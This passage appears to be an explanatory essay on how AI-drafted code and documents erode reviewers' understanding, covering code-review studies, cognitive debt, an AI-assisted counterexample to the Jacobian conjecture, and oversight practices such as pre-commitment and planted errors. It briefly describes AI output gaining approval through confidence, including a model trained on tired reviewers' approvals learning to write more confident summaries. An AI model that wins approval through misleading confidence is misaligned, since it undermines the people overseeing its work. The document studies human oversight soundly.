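In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (July 2026), Agarwal, Miller and colleagues tried to build a causal account from what programmers say about AI and code review. They collected 38,709 web articles and Reddit threads, used a language model to remove those that weren't about code review, and drew a random sample of 3,100 from 2025 and 2026. Three AI agents then labeled the claims in each document and attached a quotation to every label. One agent read neutrally, a second looked for ways AI might harm review, and the third looked for ways it might help.

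This produced 4,838 labels. The researchers worked through them largely by hand, using a model to search the quotations, and identified 26 factors, such as review load and code quality, and 67 links between them.

One factor is that the intent behind the code is lost. A reviewer can ask a human author why the code is the way it is, but an AI agent may have made a choice that no person had a reason for. According to the practitioners, this makes review slower, because reviewers have to work out what the code is for before they can judge it. It also makes review weaker, however hard they try, because they have nothing to judge the code against. For example, a reviewer can't tell whether the line that skips clinic 14 is a bug without knowing whether someone intended it. Reviewers also lose motivation. One described reviewing 5,000 lines of AI-generated code after the fact as "miserable".

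In this account, shallow review leaves a team understanding less of its code, which makes later reviews worse. Even attentive reviewers can add to the problem if they look only at the overall design and never learn how the details work.

Agarwal and colleagues present this as a theory for others to test. A link between two factors means that practitioners believe in it, but does not show how strong the effect is. There is also some evidence against the theory, including the survey by Newman and colleagues, in which missing context seemed to be getting rarer. Agarwal and colleagues also examined public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The share of merged AI-authored pull requests that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, which matched the rate for human-authored ones. However, for 40.1% of the AI-authored pull requests, the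 only person who examined the code was the developer who had invoked the agent, compared with 21.5% for human-authored ones. If that developer leaves, the team may have nobody who has read the code.

Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, reviewed 76 sources, mostly articles by practitioners. The sources describe a debt that builds up unnoticed while the code works and the tests pass, until someone has to change or repair something. One writer says that an engineer who leaves still remembers the work and leaves notes and messages behind, whereas the knowledge in an AI session disappears. Another claims that a ten-minute fix can become a four-hour investigation when nobody understands the system. Some writers consider cognitive debt an old bad habit that AI makes worse.

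*What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* reports on a 90-minute discussion that van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls (2026) led with 22 participants at a software design conference in July 2026. The group distinguished cognitive debt from skill loss, which is similar to the distinction between knowledge of the work and unaided skill. From the discussion, the researchers describe "fly-by approval", in which people who get constant requests from an agent start clicking yes without thinking, as they do with cookie banners. One participant regretted that people now ask the AI instead of a colleague, so experience no longer passes between colleagues. This fits the decline in mentoring that reviewers described to Newman and colleagues.

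These are reports and opinions, and none of the three studies measured what a team knew. The studies also aren't fully independent. Two of them draw on the same kinds of blog posts, and the number of sources in the Tavantzis review peaked in March 2026, the month after a post by Storey, who co-wrote the review, popularized the term "cognitive debt". People who worry about losing their understanding are probably more likely to write about it than people who don't.

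### Teams have always inherited other people's work

Long before AI, programmers maintained code written by people they had never met, and hospitals treated patients whose previous doctors had moved away. Storey accepts that cognitive debt is old, but argues that with AI it builds up faster and is harder to notice. A team may also not need to understand everything. One participant in the van Heesch discussion thought a team could stay fully responsible for a component without knowing how it works inside, provided it is well contained and the team can measure how it behaves.

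AI may even make inherited work easier to understand. A model can explain code on request, as Monperrus pointed out, and is still available after the programmers retire. Teams can also keep their conversations with AI agents, which may record more of the reasoning than a programmer working alone would have written down. In the example, a saved chat would have explained why the system skipped clinic 14. Naur thought that a new team should often discard a dead program and start again, and AI has made that much easier.

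But a model can recover a reason only if some trace of it survives. *Cognitive Tours* (Storey, 2026) describes an evening of fast AI-assisted work on a tool for explaining software. Storey made more than 20 changes, including a separate website and database for each team of students. The next day, an AI check found that the separate websites and databases contradicted a design decision that the project's records still listed as accepted. A new colleague who trusted the records would have believed the opposite of what the code did. Only Storey could explain that the new arrangement was a stopgap, chosen because it was quick to set up.

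### Does access to an explanation amount to understanding?

If AI can explain any part of a system on request, it may not matter whether anyone on the team already understands it. Experiments like the one by Oertel and colleagues can't settle this, because they tested individuals on code from the same session.

A better test would compare three kinds of team after several months: those that wrote their own code, those that reviewed AI drafts, and those that inherited human-written code from people who had left. It should include the last group because AI supposedly makes their situation worse. Researchers could ask each team, with and without AI, to predict the effect of removing a certain line, then to make a change that nobody had planned for. They could also insert a false explanation, such as the one about the test site, and see who noticed.

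If reviewers with AI did as well as authors, the loss of shared understanding would matter much less, at least while the AI was available. If they could describe what every line did but still accepted the false explanation, they would have access to the knowledge without understanding it. Storey plans a related study comparing explanations written by people, by AI and by both together. It will test whether readers can predict how the code behaves and apply what they learned elsewhere, but it has no results yet.

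### A correct answer that looked like a miracle

People can be certain that a mathematical result is correct without understanding it. The Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, concerns maps that turn one list of numbers into another of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. If a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is never zero, the map is reversible close up, meaning points very near each other never land on the same spot. The conjecture was that such a map must also be reversible as a whole.

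On July 19, 2026, Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample in three dimensions, found with the AI model Claude Fable:

*F*(*x*, *y*, *z*) = ( (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*), *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*), 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z* )

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). A student can check this by hand. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) produced a computer-checked verification, dated the next day, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

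The check shows that the conjecture is false but doesn't explain why. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, a July 21, 2026 post on the blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao wrote that the formula looked like "a massive miracle". More than a thousand coefficients have to cancel out for the determinant to be constant.

Tao rebuilt the map from a simple operation, multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. Someone who sees only the cubic (*t* − 1)(*t* − 2)(*t* − 3) can't tell which of the three factors was the linear one, so three different pairs give the same product. This is why three points can land on the same spot. But if the cubic changes very slightly, its roots also move only slightly, so a person who knew which factor was the linear one can still pick it out. This is why the map is reversible close up. (Tao also fixes the scale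 of the two polynomials, since doubling one and halving the other leaves the product unchanged.)

Tao then had to show that a suitable set of these pairs is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. A calculation confirmed this, but Tao had no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for why it worked. The post explained most of the counterexample's features and identified the one that remained unexplained, but it did not make the counterexample more certain.

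Mathematicians could then build on the example. *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (van Dobben de Bruyn, 2026) proves a general theorem that explains the step Tao had only calculated. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) extends another geometric explanation to build maps that send as many points as desired to the same point. In Naur's terms, these mathematicians had enough of the theory to modify the example.

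AI helped people understand the counterexample as well as find it. According to van Dobben de Bruyn, Andy Jiang used AI to find a geometric explanation within a day, and Tao discussed the problem with a chatbot and had it confirm some calculations. Tao already had access to an explanation, but as an exercise he worked out a version that used less specialized mathematics.

In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Tao warns that verified proofs may pile up faster than mathematicians can absorb them and work them into textbooks. A website that collects problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős already has dozens of AI-generated proofs. Many are probably correct, but for a substantial number, no expert has volunteered to check them, and some submitters say they aren't qualified to do so.

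Tao adds that a polished proof can be easy to read but hard to learn from. Human authors tend to leave signs of struggle at difficult points, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful step, and these show readers where to slow down. An AI proof may present the hard steps as smoothly as the routine ones.

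## Which ways of working with drafts preserve understanding?

Reviewers don't know where to slow down when a draft reads equally smoothly throughout. Atlassian, which sells software for teams, tested whether a label could warn them to read carefully. It showed 903 office workers a proposal for a self-help website meant to reduce requests for computer support. The proposal had two basic flaws. It didn't explain how employees would find the site, and it measured success by visits to the site rather than by a fall in requests. Some workers read a rough version, some read a version polished with AI, and some read the polished version with an "Early Draft" label and a request for feedback.

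People who read the polished version without the label were 22% less likely than readers of the rough version to notice the first flaw and 15% less likely to notice the second, although they spent 62% more time reviewing. The label made the proposal seem less finished, and people became as willing to criticize it as the rough version. Atlassian concludes that the label almost entirely solves the problem, but its published account doesn't give the number of flaws people found in the labeled version. The request for feedback could also explain the change. Managers and people over 45 noticed the flaws about as often in polished text as in rough text, so a label may be least useful to the experienced people who usually approve documents.

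Adding a label to a draft takes a second, but the reviewer doesn't do any more of the author's work as a result. Other practices have the reviewer do some of that work.

| Practice | What the person still has to do | Extra time | Tested on experts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a first version | Work out the content and put it into words | Most of the usual writing time | Yes, but only for how they felt about the work |
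| Commit to a judgment | Decide the main points before reading the draft | Perhaps a minute or two | Not directly |
| Explain each decision | Give a reason for accepting or rejecting | About 20 seconds per decision | No, on students |
| Check the sources | Find the evidence for each claim | Often a minute or more per claim | Not for what reviewers learn |
| Search for planted errors | Stay alert | Little for the reviewer, more for whoever plants them | Yes, for detection |
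| Work without AI | Everything | All the time that AI would save | Not directly |

### Writing a first version

People who write a rough draft first have to decide what matters before they see the AI's fluent answer. Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* describes an experiment in which about 270 professionals did short writing tasks like those in their own jobs. Some worked without AI, some pasted in the AI's text, and some used AI to develop their own ideas. According to *Write the bad first draft yourself*, a training page on this research, the last group wrote a draft by hand before asking the AI to refine it.

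Pasting AI text lowered people's sense of ownership by nearly 20% and their confidence in their own ability by nearly 10%. People who drafted first felt about the same as people who had no AI. The loss of confidence lasted through a second task that everyone did without AI. The participants were professionals familiar with this kind of work, so the experiment is more relevant to experts than most. But it measured feelings and did not test what participants knew about their texts.

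Writing the outline oneself may not be enough to preserve understanding. In *From Planning to Revision* (Gero, Long and colleagues, 2026), 253 people wrote a short argumentative essay with AI support for planning, drafting or revising, or with none. People in the drafting group wrote their own outlines, had the AI turn them into finished essays, and edited the results. All three kinds of support reduced people's sense of ownership, but planning support reduced it only slightly, and drafting support reduced it most.

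People in the drafting group credited the AI with about 57% of the text and 27% of the ideas, although they had written the outlines themselves. An outline might say only that free buses reduce traffic, which leaves the AI to choose the reasons, the examples and the answer to an objection. *From Planning to Revision* reports that people found it hard to separate the ideas from the wording, so the 27% is a rough figure.

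The drafting group's essays also scored much higher, averaging 7.27 out of nine compared with 5.69 for people without AI. People in this group changed the AI's draft more than others changed their own prose, but *Write the bad first draft yourself* reports that about nine in ten of the AI's five-word sequences survived. The essays were only 200 to 300 words long and nothing depended on them, so people may have had little reason to make the text their own.

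A writer's sense of ownership is also a poor measure of understanding. In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) tested two ways to protect ownership in a writing tool that 176 people used for workplace tasks. Coaching from the AI didn't prevent the loss of ownership. Matching suggestions to the writer's style restored some of it, but matching the style doesn't teach the writer anything about the content.

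One experiment did measure what people did later. According to the same training page, Chi and colleagues had some people write personal goals based on their own reflections, while others retyped goals that an AI had written from their reflections. The AI's goals were better, but two weeks later, 72.8% of those who had written their own had acted on at least two goals, compared with 46.6% of the others. A personal goal depends on its owner's commitment much more than a discharge note does, so the gap may be smaller for professional documents.

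Interview evidence also supports drafting before using AI. In *PeerPen* (2026), a study of AI help for people who write supportive messages to others with mental health problems, one participant felt most like the author when writing a reply first and then having the AI strengthen it. Another felt like an editor of the AI's work and wanted to write first instead. The Hechinger Report suggests that delaying AI use until after some initial drafting could be a "sweet spot", but it relies partly on the fourth session of the Kosmyna experiment, which is the hardest part of that study to interpret.

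This practice gives up much of the time that AI saves. Writing a rough version takes less time than writing a finished one, but an author who wrote only a few bullet points would be in the same position as Gero's drafting group.

### Deciding before reading

An easier option is to write down a judgment before opening the draft. Gordon could have written "cancer, doesn't believe it, ask why" before reading the scribe's note. Searching the note for those three points would have exposed the omission faster than checking whether each sentence was true.

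Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend this practice, which they call pre-commitment. They cite evidence that people agree with an AI's decision more often if they see it before forming their own. The written judgment also gives a later auditor something to compare with the final document. But people may still give up a judgment they made in advance, as participants did in the private-reasoning experiment that Fourie cites.

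Experts held on to their own judgments more firmly in *EduPanel* (2026), a test of an AI system that rates videos of teaching. They rated the videos themselves, then could revise their ratings after seeing the AI's, some of which contained planted errors. They revised 21% of their ratings when the AI was wrong and 17% when it was right, so the AI seldom misled them but also seldom changed their minds when it was right. It is also much easier to decide on a short rating before seeing the AI's work than to do the same for a ten-page contract, where the reviewer may not know which questions to answer until halfway through.

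### Explaining a decision

People who have to give a reason may notice that they don't have one. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec tested this in a university data science course (*Think Before You Accept*, 2026). Students wrote a proposal for analyzing educational data, then received eight suggestions from GPT-4.1. The researchers had instructed the model to make four of them bad. One cited an invented theory with fictitious references, one recommended irrelevant data, one drew a false conclusion from possible results, and one proposed an unsuitable structure.

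All 129 students in the main comparison accepted or rejected each suggestion, but a randomly chosen half also had to write a brief reason. Those students accepted 41% of the bad suggestions, while the others accepted 65%. They also accepted 86% of the good suggestions, compared with 81%, a difference that could easily be chance. Having to give a reason therefore made students reject more bad suggestions, with no sign that it made them reject more good ones.

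Among students who didn't simply accept all eight suggestions, explaining their decisions raised the median time from 121 seconds to 297, or about 22 seconds more per suggestion. At that rate, a reviewer who explained 30 decisions in a long report would need about 11 more minutes.

Many of the students' reasons were superficial. Students accepted bad suggestions with comments such as "worth adding", and some rejected every bad suggestion with the same phrase, "Not really necessary". Most of those who rejected the false conclusion identified what was wrong with it, but the reasons for rejecting the irrelevant data and the unsuitable structure were more mixed. Tao and colleagues measured the students' choices and didn't test whether they understood their proposals any better afterward. The students had also written the proposals themselves, so they knew much more about the work than someone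 given a finished draft.

A reviewer might find it harder to give a stock answer to a colleague than to a written prompt. Mitchell and colleagues suggest prompts such as "what evidence would change your mind?" at important moments. A reviewer can paste a written prompt into a chatbot, but a colleague who asks in person will soon find out whether the reviewer can elaborate on the answer. In Grinschgl's copying experiment, people who expected a memory test remembered more, so expecting questions may itself help reviewers. Nobody has tested this on experts who approve AI drafts.

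Software can also slow people down by delaying the AI's suggestion or making them ask for it. Tao and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) in which such obstacles made people more critical of AI suggestions. According to Mitchell and colleagues, early evidence suggests that people may like these systems less. A company that sells one can therefore lose customers to a competitor whose product has a single "accept all" button. In the experiment that Penn State describes, professionals reported up to 29% more enjoyment and satisfaction right after pasting in AI text than after writing by hand. After the later task without AI, they were 21% less satisfied with their work than people who had written by hand both times.

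### Checking claims against sources

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans, many of whom said they check AI output, for instance by comparing it with other online sources. Comparing sources works for public facts but doesn't help a doctor who needs to know what a patient said. Respondents may also check less often than they reported.

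Even a few checks can help if the reviewer chooses them well. Lijo gave an AI reviewer financial briefs, some with one planted error, and limited how many figures it could look up. With one lookup, it caught about a third of the errors, because it chose to look up the incorrect figure about twice as often as it would have by choosing at random. With nine lookups, it caught all of them. A human reviewer might choose better or worse, and would get tired.

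Looking up each claim in a draft is a good way to find false statements, but the reviewer checks only what the draft claims, and so can miss a conflict like the one between the patient's account and the pharmacy records. To learn what an author would have learned, the reviewer has to read the sources before the draft and ask what the document should say about them. This takes longer, and for a short document it may take nearly as long as writing it. No experiment has compared what experts know after each kind of review.

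### Planting known errors

A team can measure its reviewers' attention by putting errors into some drafts and counting how many they find. In the test of the teaching videos, experts caught 44% of the planted errors. They caught 51% of the errors where the AI reported something that wasn't there and 40% of those where it missed something. They also objected to 10% of the correct ratings. A team needs to know both how many errors its reviewers catch and how often they object to correct work, since a reviewer who objects to everything will catch every error.

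Planted errors might also give reviewers a reason to stay alert. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that motivating people to oversee AI gets harder and more expensive as the AI becomes more reliable. An invented example shows one way this can happen. Suppose a careful check costs a reviewer $5 worth of effort and always finds any error, and the employer pays a bonus for each error found. If 1 in 100 drafts has an error, the bonus has to be $500 to make checking worthwhile. If 1 in 1,000 does, it has to be $5,000. If the employer plants errors in another 1 in 20 drafts, a bonus of less than $100 is enough in either case. The employer pays the same on average, but the reviewer earns the bonus often enough to count on it.

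Estimating one reviewer's catch rate takes many planted errors. If a reviewer catches nine out of 20, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points, so the true rate could be from roughly a quarter to two-thirds. At one planted error per 20 drafts, even that estimate would require 400 drafts. A hospital would also need software to remove the planted errors afterward, because any that doctors missed would otherwise stay in patients' records.

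Reviewers have good reasons to object to being monitored with planted errors. Mitchell and colleagues, who favor the practice, acknowledge that it is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data to evaluate performance. Reviewers might then learn to spot the planted errors, which may look different from real ones. Paying attention also doesn't guarantee understanding, since a reviewer can become very good at finding a wrong dose without learning why the doctor chose the drug.

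### Regular work without AI

Mitchell and colleagues argue for unaided practice because "oversight degrades the overseer". Like Bainbridge, they argue that people who supervise automation lose the skills they need to supervise it. They add that training an AI on users' approvals could make this worse, because a tired reviewer who approves any confident summary trains it to write more confident summaries. Their remedy includes regular work without AI, breaks, and moving people between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task.

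The paper argues a position and reports no new experiment. Some of its evidence is weak, including the brain measurements from the Kosmyna study. To the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they adapted to search engines, Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for people to judge, whereas an agent prompts them to approve actions in a plan already running. This explains why adaptation could be harder, but doesn't show that it will fail.

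Other publications also recommend practice. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that overseers stay competent only as long as they keep using their skills. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which proposes a framework for human oversight, calls for deliberate investment in training. None of them establishes how many notes a doctor should write without AI each week. If AI caused the decline in the Polish colonoscopy study, a little practice may not be enough, because the doctors there still did some procedures without AI.

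If the documents are similar, writing a tenth of them without AI gives up a tenth of the time that AI would save by drafting them all.

### Can a team impose good habits?

People who keep thinking for themselves seem to learn more, however often they ask for help. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* reports an experiment in which 124 adults solved puzzles by using five clues to put six objects in order. They worked alone at first. During the next 20 minutes, about two-thirds of them could click a button to reveal one object's correct position, which slightly lowered their score. Everyone then solved more puzzles without help.

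For each puzzle, the researchers measured the share of time a person spent working before first asking for help. Among people of equal starting ability, those who worked alone for a larger share of the time improved more. The number of requests made no apparent difference. In the researchers' statistical model, one more minute of independent work out of 20 minutes was associated with 1.5% higher accuracy later and 2.5% faster answers.

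This result is fragile. The 95% range for the effect of independent work ran from almost zero (0.002) to 0.246 and overlapped with the range for the number of requests, so the experiment doesn't clearly show that one matters more than the other. Also, 75 of the 124 people never asked for help, because they couldn't or chose not to, and the researchers counted all of their time as independent.

Even a strong association wouldn't prove that imposing the habit would work. Suppose keen people think for three minutes before asking for help, while bored people think for one minute and improve less. If keenness causes both the thinking and the improvement, locking the help button for three minutes will only make the bored people wait. They may spend the extra two minutes looking at their phones, which the software will record as independent work. Similarly, the developers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment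 who questioned the AI about its code may have been the most curious to begin with.

The researchers did assign the price of help at random. People who paid less per request later took an average of 112 seconds per puzzle without help, compared with 92 for people who had never had access to it, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Accuracy was about the same. Cheap help therefore seems to have slowed later work, but this doesn't show that a forced delay would prevent the problem. The experiment by Tao and colleagues is better evidence that a rule can work, because the researchers randomly assigned the requirement to write reasons. The requirement improved students' choices even though many put little effort into their reasons.

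An Iowa State University study of writing with AI drew on students' own reflections. According to The Jerusalem Post, students got better results when they brought their own expertise, gave the AI context and corrected its output. Their effort may have moved from writing to planning, evaluating, revising and deciding what to delegate. Students working this way could still do much of the thinking, but the researchers don't claim that they became better writers. Students who already knew the subject may also have found it easier to correct the AI, so telling weaker students to do the same might not help much.

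### Choosing which tenth to write

Few teams have time to write everything carefully. A hypothetical patent team produces 100 documents a month and has time to write ten itself. Writing an application takes six hours longer than reviewing an AI draft, and writing a letter takes one hour longer. The team estimates how many serious errors it would avoid by writing each kind of document itself, and how many hours of work such an error would cause.

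| Kind of document | Number | Errors avoided by writing | Cost of an error | Average saving per document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine letter | 70 | 1 in 100 | 5 hours | 0.05 hours |
| Familiar technology, major client | 15 | 1 in 100 | 400 hours | 4 hours |
| New technology, major client | 5 | 5 in 100 | 400 hours | 20 hours |
| New technology, minor filing | 10 | 5 in 100 | 40 hours | 2 hours |

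Preventing errors justifies the six extra hours only for the five applications on new technology for major clients. Mistakes in major clients' familiar applications would do just as much harm, but the lawyers know what those should contain, so they can review them well. For these, they could note the main claim they expect before opening each draft, then check the draft against the inventor's notes.

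That leaves time for five more documents. The familiar applications for major clients come next in the table, but the team also needs juniors who can draft. If the training a junior gets from writing a minor filing is worth five hours, the filing's total value rises to seven hours, which is more than the time it takes. A junior would also learn from writing a major client's application, but a mistake in it would do ten times as much harm. The juniors therefore write four minor filings, and a senior questions them about their choices. They also write one routine letter with the AI switched off, so that the team can see whether they can draft without it.

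The team should make these choices from the inventor's notes, before it generates any drafts. A model may describe an unusual invention as if it were a familiar one, and a lawyer who sorts the finished drafts could then put the invention in the wrong row. The five hours for training is the least certain number, because the benefit may come years later and at another firm.
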